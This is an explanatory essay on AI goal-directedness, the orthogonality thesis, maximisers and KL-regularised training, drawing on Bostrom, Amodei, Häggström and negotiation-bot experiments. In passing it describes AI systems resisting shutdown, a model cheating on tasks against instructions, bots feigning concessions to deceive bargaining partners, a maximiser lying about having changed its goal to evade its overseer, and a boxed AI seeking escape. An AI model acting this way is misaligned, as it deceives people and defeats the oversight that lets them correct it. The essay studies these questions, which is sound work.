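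All current cutting-edge language models are reinforcement-learning agents built on a purely predictive base, according to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025). So the argument for the safety of imitators does not cover the leading chatbots, by the account of the two people who made it.

Bengio and colleagues expect agents too. One of the three uses they propose for a Scientist AI is as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. This would help only where developers installed it. In the same paper, they warn that some operators may deliberately release self-preserving systems because they underestimate the risk, think the profit is worth it, or want machines to replace humanity.

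Grace doubts that the market favours maximisers. If maximisers tend to do things their owners don't want, customers have a reason to avoid them, even when the side effects are minor. She observes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. She expects companies to settle on systems that achieve most of what users want without intolerable side effects. Those systems would still have more agency than is good for society, because some of the side effects fall on other people.

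In 2022 she sketched one future in which demand was mostly for systems that turn an input into an output, such as a description into a picture, and agents were a small part of the economy. That now looks wrong, since by 2025 the leading companies were concentrating on agents that can plan and act across almost every kind of task. But a system that plans well for a customer need not maximise anything. In another of her sketches, AI systems work to make Walmart profitable or direct traffic, and they plan and forecast competently without any drive to remake the universe to increase retail profits. The trend towards agents fits that future as well as it fits the frightening one in which AI systems do have such a drive.

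### Danger from obedient and ordinary systems

An AI with no lasting goal of its own can help cause a catastrophe if its user wants one. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, asks readers of his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* to assume that every AI does exactly what its user wants. He argues that mass killing requires both motive and ability, which rarely occur together. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose. The cult Aum Shinrikyo had the motive, and killed 14 people with nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995, but it failed to make biological weapons. An obedient AI with a virologist's knowledge could supply the missing ability.

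The same machine could refuse such requests if its makers had trained it to, and if it kept refusing under pressure, it would have something like a stable preference. In this case, a machine with no preferences of its own is more dangerous than one with a few good ones.

Other writers describe catastrophes that nobody intends. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock brings it down. She compares the second kind to climate change, where no single emission matters much. In her scenario for 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated media have made public debate almost impossible, and household devices have become easy targets for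 hackers. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, distrust prevents governments from cooperating, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

None of the systems in this story needs a goal of its own. The trading programs, recommendation systems and surveillance systems just do the tasks they were built for. The cyberattack is harder to classify, because Kasirzadeh calls it orchestrated without saying who is behind it, but the attacker could as easily be a hostile government as a hostile machine.

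The scenario shows that such a collapse is coherent but does little to show that it is likely. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and gives the spread of COVID-19 as an example. The pandemic shows how quickly a shock can travel, but societies recovered from it, and her hypothesis requires an irreversible collapse.

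Jan Kulveit and his co-authors raise a similar worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), that people may lose their influence without any machine trying to take it. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI gradually takes over those roles, institutions will have less need to consider what people want.

Corporations offer some evidence on both sides of this dispute. Grace rewrites the usual argument for AI risk with "corporations" in place of AI systems. Corporations pursue goals, seek power, have abilities far beyond any individual's, and have aims that differ from everyone else's. The rewritten argument implies disaster, yet people don't generally consider corporations an existential threat. This may be partly because corporations consist of people, who can refuse to go along with them. Kulveit worries about a world in which institutions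 no longer need the people in them.

*Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers* argues that AIs with human-like values could also be dangerous, since humans themselves fight wars over scarce resources. Each side may attack mainly because it expects the other to. People and advanced AIs could end up in the same position, even if the AIs' goals were no stranger than a rival country's. AI Frontiers recommends giving sufficiently capable systems the right to make contracts, own property and bring certain lawsuits, so that both sides would gain more from cooperating. This assumes the AIs have stable interests, since a right to own property is of no use to a program whose only goal is to book a flight.

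### Many motives instead of one

The article claims in its title that existing language models are not maximisers of any kind. It explains that developers train them to imitate human text, so their goals tend to look vaguely human, and that they became excellent reasoners without becoming maximisers. It attributes most of the gain in reasoning to imitation. This is in tension with its account of newer reasoning models, which have a second training phase that rewards correct answers to hard problems. The article compares this phase to the training of AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games with strategies people found alien, and warns that the phase could push language models back towards strange goals.

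Amodei makes a similar criticism of the older arguments but goes into more detail about the machines. He says the arguments rest on an unstated assumption that an AI must be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". In his account, a model picks up a vast range of human-like motives and characters from the text it learns to predict. Later training mostly selects among those characters instead of installing a new goal. It can also teach the model how to do a task, so the model doesn't have to work out every step from the goal. He rejects the claim that first principles show misalignment to be inevitable, or even probable.

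Amodei is still worried, because AI systems already behave in many strange ways, and he expects some of that behaviour to be coherent and persistent, and some to be destructive. A model might conclude from reading about ethics that humanity deserves to die for killing animals, or that it is in a video game whose aim is to eliminate the other players. It might also just have a power-hungry personality, like a person who enjoys being an evil mastermind more than achieving the mastermind's aims. Claude's behaviour in one of Anthropic's experiments looks more like acting out a character than pursuing a goal. It cheated on tasks after the researchers had told it not to, and according to Amodei, it then decided that it must be a "bad person" and began to misbehave in other ways.

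A reply on LessWrong, *On the Adolescence of Technology*, objects that having many motives may not prevent monomaniacal behaviour. Suppose an agent values two things, and more of either is worth less and less to it. If x and y are the amounts of resources it spends on each, let the total value be

(1 − e^(−x)) + (1 − 1/(1 + y))

Both terms approach 1, the first much faster than the second. The agent does best when x = 2 ln(1 + y), because one more unit would then add the same value to either term. If y is a million, x is only about 28. With enough resources, an agent of this kind therefore puts almost all of them into one of its two aims, although it cares about both.

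The result depends on the formula for total value. If it is ln x + ln y, the agent divides its resources equally between its two aims, however rich it becomes. If those aims were making paperclips and staples, there would still be nothing left for people. With either formula the agent is maximising a total, and Amodei's main point is that language models don't behave as though they were adding up a total.

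The same reply denies that the single goal is a hidden assumption, and says that people argued carefully for it, for example by appealing to consistency. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples will pay a little for each swap and lose money getting back to the fruit she started with. A clever agent would notice such losses and correct its preferences until they fitted a single scale. Grace accepts that this creates some pressure towards maximising, but doubts that it must succeed. In her example, an agent ranks apples above bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, ranks oranges above pears, and ranks pears above apples. It notices the conflict over oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, but its preferences still run in a circle. She thinks most corrections would probably do better than this one. How fast an agent would become consistent,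 and whether it would become consistent enough to be dangerous, are empirical questions that the argument leaves open.

Amodei's evidence comes from present models, many of them his own company's. He concedes that systems become more coherent as they take on longer tasks, so the variety of motives he describes could shrink as they improve. But the danger he fears requires only that a destructive motive last long enough to be carried out, even if it is one of several.

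### How much goal pursuit each danger needs

Misuse requires the least goal-directedness. A terrorist can use a system that only answers questions, though one that persists at tasks would do more of the work for him. Accumulating social harm and gradual disempowerment require only ordinary commercial systems that do their jobs, because the damage comes from how many systems there are and how institutions adapt to them.

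A machine can resist shutdown during a task simply because it persists at that task. To plan against people over months or years, it needs preferences that last from one task to the next. These preferences may be mixed and rather human, as in Amodei's examples or in a conflict over resources. They don't have to cover every decision the machine makes, just as a person plotting a coup can spend most of the week on harmless things.

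Unlimited maximising is needed only for the most extreme claim, that almost any goal, however innocent, would lead a capable AI to take everything. After listing her objections, Grace still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, though she doesn't see how anyone could find it overwhelmingly likely. This position is sensible if the claim of near-certainty depends on unlimited maximising and the more modest worry does not.

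TheAncientGeek was therefore asking for more than his opponents needed to show. To want to get out and keep trying after the first guard refused, a boxed AI would need a lasting preference that confinement frustrates and some persistence, but it would not have to be as relentless as AIXI. His demand for proof still applies to this weaker combination, because nobody can assume that a machine that understands people well will keep a preference they would object to.

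## Whether a machine that understands people can keep an arbitrary goal

A machine that talked as well as a person would have to understand people's reasons, including their reasons for objecting to its goal. If understanding those reasons always changed the goal, no machine could be both fluent and devoted to something people hate.

According to the orthogonality thesis, there is no such link. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point represents an agent. Under the thesis, more or less every such agent is logically possible. A highly intelligent machine could want nothing except to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi for ever.

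The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple machine might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent machine that urgently wanted to be stupid would soon reduce its own intelligence. Armstrong admits that the thesis is false if taken literally, and excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. He also excludes goals that are too unwieldy to use, such as one that takes the agent twenty years to look up, but this doesn't rule out a goal like making paperclips.

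Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so the thesis doesn't imply that a paperclip maximiser would be reasonable. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit considers this preference irrational. Bostrom doesn't take a side, because the man could be extremely good at arranging for all his suffering to fall on Tuesdays either way.

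David Hume held that beliefs motivate action only when combined with a desire. If he was right, a machine could learn any moral truth without being motivated to act on it. Bostrom argues that his orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, could be true even if Hume was wrong. A strong enough desire might override any beliefs that could motivate an agent on their own, or a highly intelligent agent might never form such beliefs. He adds in a footnote that a combination can be logically possible without being easy to build, so the thesis concerns only logical possibility.

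### Whether AIXI is a good example

Armstrong defends the thesis for theoretical agents by pointing to AIXI, which could also converse if its reward depended on it.

AIXI can predict what people would say about the worth of paperclips, and can say it too, but nothing it learns can change what it counts as reward, because its equation has no step for doing so. A critic can therefore say that AIXI keeps its goal only because it can't question that goal. AIXI shows that fluent speech can go with a fixed goal, but not that an agent able to question its goal would keep it.

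Armstrong also has an argument that doesn't use AIXI. He imagines connecting a superintelligent oracle to a machine of ordinary human ability that has some goal G. If the machine always picks the option that the oracle predicts will best serve G, the pair works as a superintelligence with goal G. Anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis has to explain why nobody could build the oracle or why nobody could connect it to the machine.

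The argument assumes that the second machine can have goal G. Armstrong defines a human-level AI as one that does any task at least as well as an average person, including composing ironic limericks and debating the role of religion in politics. This definition makes the machine fluent, but it doesn't show that a fluent machine could have any goal. To support that claim, he points to the variety of human motives, from those of religious saints to those of serial killers, and to ways of extending it. One way, which he calls more speculative, is to copy the mind of a charity worker who is obsessed with saving lives in countries she never visits, and replace "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips in the universe". His opponents would ask whether the altered worker, who still understands everything she used to, would examine her new obsession and give it up.

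### Telling the machine to stop

One LessWrong commenter argued, roughly, that a machine that understands people would give up an arbitrary goal if a speaker it trusted told it that doing so would be good. On this argument, a machine can't pass even simple tests of conversation unless it understands abstract ideas, so it will understand the sentence "it would be good for you not to make any more paperclips". If the speaker has already told it 100 billion things, and it has found every one of them at least 99.999 per cent likely to be true, it will almost certainly believe the new sentence too, and will stop. The commenter considered anything that can't follow this reasoning not to be intelligent in any meaningful sense.

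The speaker's record is impressive and would take about 3,200 years to compile at one statement a second, but the machine presumably verified those statements by comparing them with the world. It is unclear what the machine could compare a claim about goodness with, so a speaker who has always been right about chemistry may have no special authority on what is good.

Even if the machine believes the sentence, its response depends on what the speaker means by "good for you". If the speaker means that stopping now will lead to more paperclips later, perhaps because the factory is about to catch fire, the machine will stop, and it will still be a paperclip maximiser. If the speaker means that stopping would be morally better, the machine can agree and carry on. Suppose it expects 1,000 paperclips tomorrow if it continues and none if it stops. Learning that stopping is morally better doesn't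 change either estimate, so the machine still chooses to continue because it expects more paperclips that way.

The commenter conceded that the argument isn't conclusive, since the machine might understand the claim and reply that nothing is good except making paperclips, but thought this unlikely because abstract reasoners seem to treat claims about what is good like claims about other facts. That reasonably describes people, but people usually want to do what is good, or at least to have others think well of them, and this desire lets their beliefs about what is good affect what they do. The argument is incomplete without a reason to think that every fluent machine would have such a desire.

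### Misunderstood instructions

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, objects to stories in which an AI obeys its instructions so literally that it causes a disaster. In the story behind the title, programmers tell an AI to maximise human happiness, and it puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. In another, from Yudkowsky, an AI trained to recognise smiling faces fills the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Bill Hibbard, whose proposal Yudkowsky was criticising, replied that such an AI would have to be clever enough to control the galaxy yet too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face.

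Loosemore builds on this complaint to argue that such an AI would contradict itself. An advanced AI would know that its abstract concepts have fuzzy edges, that its probabilities may be wrong, and that it often has to cut its reasoning short for lack of time. So when its programmers protest that the drip violently conflicts with what they meant, it should suspect that its reasoning is wrong. He says the stories make sense only if the AI treats its conclusions as beyond question, which he calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". Loosemore expects that a machine that knew it was fallible but acted as if it were infallible would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to weigh many weak considerations together, as he believes human brains do. He adds that about seven billion working minds of that kind exist, and none of the rigidly logical kind.

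The usual reply is that the machine need not be mistaken about anything. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, explains Yudkowsky's position that the AI would listen to the protests, believe them, and understand that its programmers now regard its goal as an error. It would carry on because nobody had programmed it to want what its programmers want.

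Which side is right depends on how the machine stores its goal. Its designers might tell it to bring about human happiness, whatever that turns out to be, and to treat what people say as evidence of what happiness is. People's protests would then show that the drip is not happiness. Loosemore is right about this machine, because it would fail at its own goal if it ignored them.

The designers might instead build a machine that maximises the score from a fixed piece of software. Suppose the software gives a laughing child 0.97 for happiness and a microscopic smiley 0.99. The machine can know that every human would call the second score absurd, but the smiley still scores higher, and more smileys than children fit in the same space. If the machine takes account of its own fallibility, it will check again whether smileys really score 0.99, but it has no reason to question whether it should pursue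 high scores. Nor would it redesign itself as Loosemore predicts, because it would judge each possible redesign by the score it expected to get.

The same distinction helps with a puzzle Loosemore raises. Yudkowsky had considered adding code that makes an AI check whether its programmers are satisfied, and warned that the AI might rewire their brains to make them satisfied. Loosemore asks why an AI that has to check with its programmers before acting would operate on their brains before checking. It wouldn't if checking is a rule about what has to happen first, but it could if the programmers' satisfaction is just another quantity to increase, since brain surgery is one way to increase it.

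Loosemore has therefore found a real contradiction, but only in stories about the first kind of machine. A machine of the second kind could be perfectly fluent without contradiction.

### One word for two abilities

TheAncientGeek complained that people use the same name for a talker and a maximiser. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make a similar complaint about the word "intelligence". They reduce the standard argument for existential risk to two premises. The first, which they call the singularity claim, is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis.

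They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The singularity claim needs general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The orthogonality thesis needs only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. General intelligence includes the ability to reflect on goals, as people can. Someone raised to count grains of sand, for example, could come to think it was a waste of her life. If the two premises are about different abilities, the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

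A defender could try to use instrumental intelligence in both premises. Müller and Cannon answer with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary, vastly improved version of a program that plays the board game Go. According to people who fear such machines, it could work out that it will lose if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. To have any of these thoughts, it must consider the world beyond the board. Yet the same people seem to assume that it could never think that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that it should avoid stabbing people because stabbing hurts. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. A machine that can consider only the board isn't an existential threat, and they see no reason why one that can consider the rest of the world should be unable to question its goal.

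The mathematician Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He separates being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent Go player could consider anything that a person can. But greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because intelligence includes the ability to reject falsehoods. One thought the machine supposedly can't have is that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the claim is false and the machine's intelligence leads it to reject it. If it means more violations of the Ten Commandments, the machine can accept that the claim is true without caring about those violations.

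Such a machine could also reflect on its final goal. Suppose something prompts a paperclip maximiser to wonder whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. Since it hasn't changed its goal yet, it would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to. Its current goal would nearly always lead to more.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above this narrow standard and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, not to make as many as possible.

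This answer keeps the thesis coherent by definition. If any machine that changes its mind was never a paperclip maximiser, then it is trivially true that paperclip maximisers don't change their minds in this way. But it doesn't follow that a machine built to make paperclips will be a paperclip maximiser. Häggström concedes that his answer is somewhat circular, since it assumes that stable final goals of this kind are possible.

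Müller and Cannon's paper also drew many objections on LessWrong. A user called VCM, which matches Vincent C. Müller's initials, replied as a co-author. VCM stressed that they were disputing only this argument for existential risk from AI, not the risk itself. They also assumed that if a machine reflects on its goals, the results won't be random. This is weaker than assuming the results will be good for people, since a machine could reason its way to a goal that people would hate.

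In reply to a critic, VCM wrote that readers need only agree that it is worth considering whether a world with more pleasure is better than one with more pain. On the paper's interpretation, the orthogonality thesis means that a machine cannot consider this. But Bostrom's thesis is about which goals an agent can have and doesn't limit what the agent can think about.

More importantly, VCM admitted having no theory of how an agent's goals are related, and allowed that an agent might need some immovable goal before it can judge anything. If so, Häggström's machine reflects in the only way any agent can, and its immovable goal happens to be paperclips. VCM also said that people who picture AI as purely instrumental should explain how that picture fits the machines engineers are actually building, and not just the standard theory of rational choice. This demand is fair, but it concerns what people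 can or probably will build.

### A conversation with a paperclip maximiser

Suppose a paperclip maximiser runs a factory, and an engineer called Anna tries to talk it into stopping. She first says that the factory is using steel that a hospital needs. The machine agrees, and describes the harm more fully than she did.

Anna then explains that her team only wanted enough paperclips for the office, and that they gave the machine the wrong goal by mistake. Loosemore would expect the machine to change course, because it has learned that its instructions don't match their purpose. It would if its goal were to serve that purpose, but its goal is to make paperclips, so it accepts that her team made a mistake and keeps the factory running.

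Next she tells it that stopping would be good. She has never told it anything false, so according to the argument from conversation, it should stop. The machine asks whether she means that stopping would lead to more paperclips. She says no, she just means it would be good. It believes her, and still expects the same number of paperclips from each choice.

Anna now asks whether paperclips are worth wanting at all. Müller and Cannon think a general intelligence could change its goal at this point. They would find it strange if a mind that understood everything else she had said could not take this question seriously. Häggström thinks it could take the question seriously, compare the possible goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and keep the one it has.

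A machine whose goal is to maximize paperclips can have a reason to give up that goal. Suppose it has a million paperclips in a warehouse, and someone demands that it change its goal to preserving forests. If it refuses, she will turn it off and melt down every paperclip in the building. If it agrees, she will keep the million and buy nine million more. Agreeing leaves more paperclips, so the machine rewrites its goal. In Häggström's version, a more powerful AI makes the threat and offers 10¹⁷ paperclips, a heap the size of Sweden's highest mountain. Bostrom also accepts that an agent may change its final goals in special cases, for example to make itself a partner that others can trust.

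This last step works only if Anna can read the machine's program. Otherwise, the machine can claim to have changed its goal and wait for her to leave. It could have claimed this at any earlier step if it expected that to produce more paperclips. Anna therefore can't find out who is right by talking to it, because a machine she had persuaded and an eloquent machine that was lying might say the same things.

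### Fluent people with fixed ends

A con artist has to understand his victims well. He uses what he knows about a widow's hopes and fears to steal her savings, even though he could probably explain why this is wrong as clearly as she could. So even in humans, understanding what is good for someone doesn't guarantee respect for it.

The con artist is a poor example of single-mindedness. He wants the money for other things, he is afraid of prison, and he may retire when he has enough. A fanatic is a better example, because one cause can govern most of his choices for decades. But fanatics usually believe that their cause is good, and one might abandon it if a teacher he trusted convinced him it was evil, as the argument from conversation predicts. The con artist's indifference and the fanatic's devotion don't show that one mind can have both, just as lithium, which floats, and tungsten, which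 withstands heat, don't show that one metal can do both.

Häggström suggests that a heroin addict who robs his poor old mother to pay for his next dose comes closer to combining both traits in one person. The addict may love his mother and know that robbing her is wrong, and do it anyway. But many addicts wish they didn't want the drug, while a paperclip maximiser has no other desire that could make it regret wanting paperclips.

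One of Müller and Cannon's critics on LessWrong offered a thought experiment that comes closer still. Suppose you become certain that everyone you love is in a secret prison and that the people around you are unconscious characters in a simulation. Your loved ones will go free if white wins a particular game of Go, but their captors will torture them forever if black wins. You would bribe the player with the black stones to lose. You would protect your own life to keep playing, and you would keep a promise to one of the characters only if your reputation might affect the game. You would talk as well as you do now, and could still discuss whether some things matter more than Go. But your devotion to the game would come from love for the prisoners, so the example doesn't show that anyone could value Go this way for its own sake.

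These examples are good evidence that fluency can coexist with a lasting, harmful preference and the persistence to act on it, which is enough to make an AI dangerous. They are weaker evidence about single-mindedness as extreme as AIXI's, because people want many things. They are also weaker evidence about truly strange goals, because Armstrong's saints and serial killers are all human, and Bostrom regards human minds as a small, tight cluster among all possible minds.

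### Contradiction or improbability

To show that fluency contradicts keeping an objectionable goal, an argument has to rule out every fluent machine that keeps one. Müller and Cannon point out that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result. This supports the claim that a general intelligence can change its goal, but there would be a contradiction only if a fluent machine had to change any objectionable goal it had.

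Häggström's "Moral Realism Tall Order" consists of three claims that would together make the change unavoidable: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that learns them will act on them. Philosophers dispute all three. If all three are true, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is impossible, unless maximising paperclips is morally right. Bostrom would reply that a machine might plan superbly and still lack some other faculty that moral understanding requires. That reply works only if "sufficiently intelligent" means more than being good at planning.

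Even the Tall Order doesn't show that fluency rules out a bad goal. A fluent machine needs only an ordinary person's skill at conversation, and people with that skill often do what they know to be wrong. If moral truth becomes irresistible only at some higher level of understanding, a machine below that level could pass a strong Turing test and keep its goal. These arguments don't make it incoherent for a machine to be both fluent and single-minded in pursuing a goal. For a superintelligence, the combination is coherent unless the Tall Order is true.

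Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but thinks it deserves some probability. Someone who gives it a 20 per cent chance and expects objective morality to protect human beings should lower an estimated 10 per cent risk of catastrophe to 8 per cent. That expectation is open to doubt, and Müller and Cannon themselves say there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best.

The arguments are more convincing as reasons to think the pairing improbable. Häggström, who credits Armstrong with the idea, describes the possibility that machines that keep revising their goals might settle on one of a limited number of stable goals, instead of all reaching the same one or each keeping whatever it started with. Making paperclips might not be one of them. It may also be hard to give a machine such a goal at all. Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an AI that counts sand or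 makes paperclips than one with human-like values. The LessWrong commenter who argued from conversation thought the reverse, because a mind has to learn what a paperclip is, while the drives people are born with are much simpler. Which of them is right depends on how a learning machine acquires its goals, and no definition of intelligence can settle that.

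## How a language model is joined to a goal, and when its fluency survives

A language model and AIXI both depend on a predictor. AIXI uses its predictions to find the action with the highest expected reward, while a language model samples from its own. Engineers can therefore keep a trained predictor and change only the rule that turns its predictions into replies.

### One predictor and two rules

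*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) tested both rules on bots that bargained in English. Two players had to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each had a private list of the items' values, which totalled 10 points for the whole collection, and both scored nothing if they failed to agree. The researchers collected 5,808 such conversations between people and trained a network to predict them word by word, including both players' messages and the final division.

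The basic bot sampled its messages from this network. It wrote fluent English but bargained badly because it was too willing to compromise. The planning bot used the same network to sample 10 candidate messages, played out the rest of the conversation five times after each one, and sent the candidate with the highest average score. It could play out the conversation because the network predicted both players' messages. Choosing the highest-scoring candidate is AIXI's rule applied to a shortlist. The shortlist also helps keep the bot's English fluent, since every candidate is something the network predicts a person might write.

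Two basic bots playing each other scored about 5.5 points each. The planning bot beat the basic bot 7.3 points to 5.1. Against people, most of whom seemed not to realise they were dealing with a machine, planning raised the bot's average from 4.7 to 5.2.

The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train the network for points before letting it plan. This version beat the basic bot by 8.3 to 4.2 and people by 4.6 to 4.2, but it reached a deal with people only 57 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the basic bot. It had trained against a bot that gave in more easily than people do. It tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, and many people left with nothing rather than give in. Because of these failed negotiations, it earned fewer points against people than planning alone had.

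Some of these bots asked for an item that was worth nothing to them, then gave it up as if it were a concession. Nobody had programmed them to do this. A bot that samples its messages will seldom deceive, because the people in the training data were mostly honest, but a bot that plans will deceive whenever it predicts that doing so will earn more points.

The planning bot is fluent and chooses each message by expected reward, so one machine can combine fluency with the pursuit of a goal on a very small scale. Its world has only three kinds of object, and its conversations last only a few turns.

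### The formula between sampling and maximising

Developers of general chatbots usually train the reward into the model instead of planning every message. If the model is trained only for reward, its language suffers. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best strategy is then to put all the probability on the single text with the highest reward, even if the reward perfectly captures what people want. A model rewarded for jokes would tell its best joke every time. The paper cites work on translation, summarising, storytelling and dialogue in which training for reward made the text less fluent or less varied.

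The usual remedy is to charge the model for departing from its original behaviour. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives to reply x, q(x) the probability after training, and r(x) the reward for that reply. The aim is to choose q to maximise

Σ q(x) r(x) − β Σ q(x) ln(q(x) ÷ p(x))

The left-hand sum is the average reward. The right-hand sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model has moved from the old one. It is zero if the two models are identical and large if the new model often gives replies the old one almost never gave. The positive number β sets how heavily this movement is penalized.

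*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best q. At the optimum, moving a sliver of probability from one reply to another must bring no gain, so the quantity

r(x) − β (ln(q(x) ÷ p(x)) + 1)

must be the same for every reply. Rearranging gives ln q(x) = ln p(x) + r(x)/β + a constant, and therefore

q(x) = p(x) × e^(r(x)/β) ÷ Z

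Z is the sum of p(x) × e^(r(x)/β) over all replies, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The extremes are easiest to see by comparing two replies, a and b:

q(a) ÷ q(b) = (p(a) ÷ p(b)) × e^((r(a) − r(b))/β)

If β is very large, the exponent is close to zero and the last factor is close to 1, so the new model gives replies in nearly the same proportions as the old one. It is an imitator. If a earns more than b, the exponent grows without limit as β shrinks towards zero, and b's share falls towards zero. In the limit, the model gives only the replies with the highest reward and becomes a maximiser, except that a reply with an original probability of exactly zero stays at zero.

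Suppose a model can give three replies, with these probabilities and rewards:

| Reply | Original probability | Reward | Probability at β = 1 | Probability at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.0006 |
| B | 0.09 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.003 |
| C | 0.01 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.996 |

At β = 1, the formula multiplies the original probabilities by 1, e and e³, which gives about 0.90, 0.24 and 0.20. Dividing each by their total, 1.35, gives the new probabilities. The model still gives its usual reply most of the time. C becomes as likely as A when β falls to about 0.67. At β = 0.25, the multiplier for C is e¹², or about 163,000, and the model gives C almost every time.

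The trained model stays fluent only if the highest-scoring replies are good language. If C is a persuasive sentence that people seldom think of, the model becomes more eloquent than before. If C is nonsense that the scoring program mistakenly rates highly, the model loses its fluency, even though the formula gives the same numbers in both cases.

The penalty protects better against nonsense that the original model would almost never produce. If C's original probability were one in a trillion, its probability at β = 0.25 would be less than one in 30 million, and the model would mostly give reply B. But C would still overtake B once β fell below about 0.08.

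Two replies with equal rewards keep their original proportions whatever β is. If a hundred ways of wording a request all work equally well, even a model with a tiny β will choose among them roughly as a person would. Such a model would be almost perfectly single-minded and still sound natural. This works only if the rewards are equal, because a small β magnifies small differences. At β = 0.001, an advantage of 0.01 in reward multiplies the odds by about 22,000.

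The formula also applies to long tasks. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves it for an agent that receives a single reward for its whole sequence of actions. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), the same objective covers rewards based on human preferences and rewards for answers that a program can check, though many training methods only approximate it.

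### Whether the result is still a maximiser

A strictly single-minded system gives weight only to its goal. A model trained with any positive β does not meet this definition, because its training gives human-like replies some extra weight even when they earn less reward.

Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that this kind of training should be understood as Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, rather than as reward maximisation. The original model supplies the starting beliefs, and the reward acts as evidence about which replies are wanted. They add that training for reward without the penalty ruins the language, whereas some other methods that keep the model close to a target distribution work well without maximising reward. They conclude that the training works because of the penalty.

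This explains well why trained chatbots remain fluent, but it doesn't show that they can't be close to maximisers. The strength of the update depends on β. *Conditioning Predictive Models* observes that a strong penalty keeps the update modest, while a very weak one makes the model update as if the evidence were certain. An imitator updated that far gives the highest-scoring reply, just as a maximiser would.

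The penalty may matter less in practice than in the formula. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. The usual training algorithm already limits how far the model can move at each step. Today's chatbots may therefore be fluent partly because their training ends before the reward has had its full effect.

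### Where the language drifts

When Lewis and his colleagues had two bargaining bots learn from each other and updated both bots during training, their messages diverged from human language. The bots earned points for agreeing on a division, which they could do in any code they shared. The researchers therefore trained one bot at a time against a fixed partner that imitated people. After every four updates for reward, they gave the bot in training one update on the original human conversations.

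These measures mostly worked. Lewis and colleagues read the new sentences their basic model produced and found that the overwhelming majority were fluent English. Training for reward made real human messages slightly harder for the network to predict. Perplexity, the usual measure of this difficulty, rose from 5.47 to 5.86, which could reflect a different bargaining strategy as well as worse English. The fully trained bot's one obvious fault was to start a message with "Deal" and then make a counter-offer, possibly because human partners in the data rarely went on arguing after that word.

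*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes another kind of drift. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero to solve problems in mathematics, coding and logic, writing out its reasoning before answering. The model earned reward for a correct answer and for marking where its reasoning began and ended, but the reward did not depend on how the reasoning was written. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, but its reasoning became hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. It was also weak at writing and at answering general questions.

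DeepSeek did use a penalty, but set β to only 0.001. It also replaced the reference model, from which the penalty measures distance, with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps. This matters because the effects multiply. If each round reached the optimum, n rounds would give

q(x) ∝ p(x) × e^(n × r(x)/β)

where the sign ∝ means "is proportional to". In the three-reply example, four rounds at β = 1 give the same result as one round at β = 0.25. DeepSeek trained for 10,400 steps, or 26 such rounds. Real training doesn't reach the optimum every 400 steps, so the formula exaggerates how far the model moved, but a reference that keeps moving can't hold a model close to where it began.

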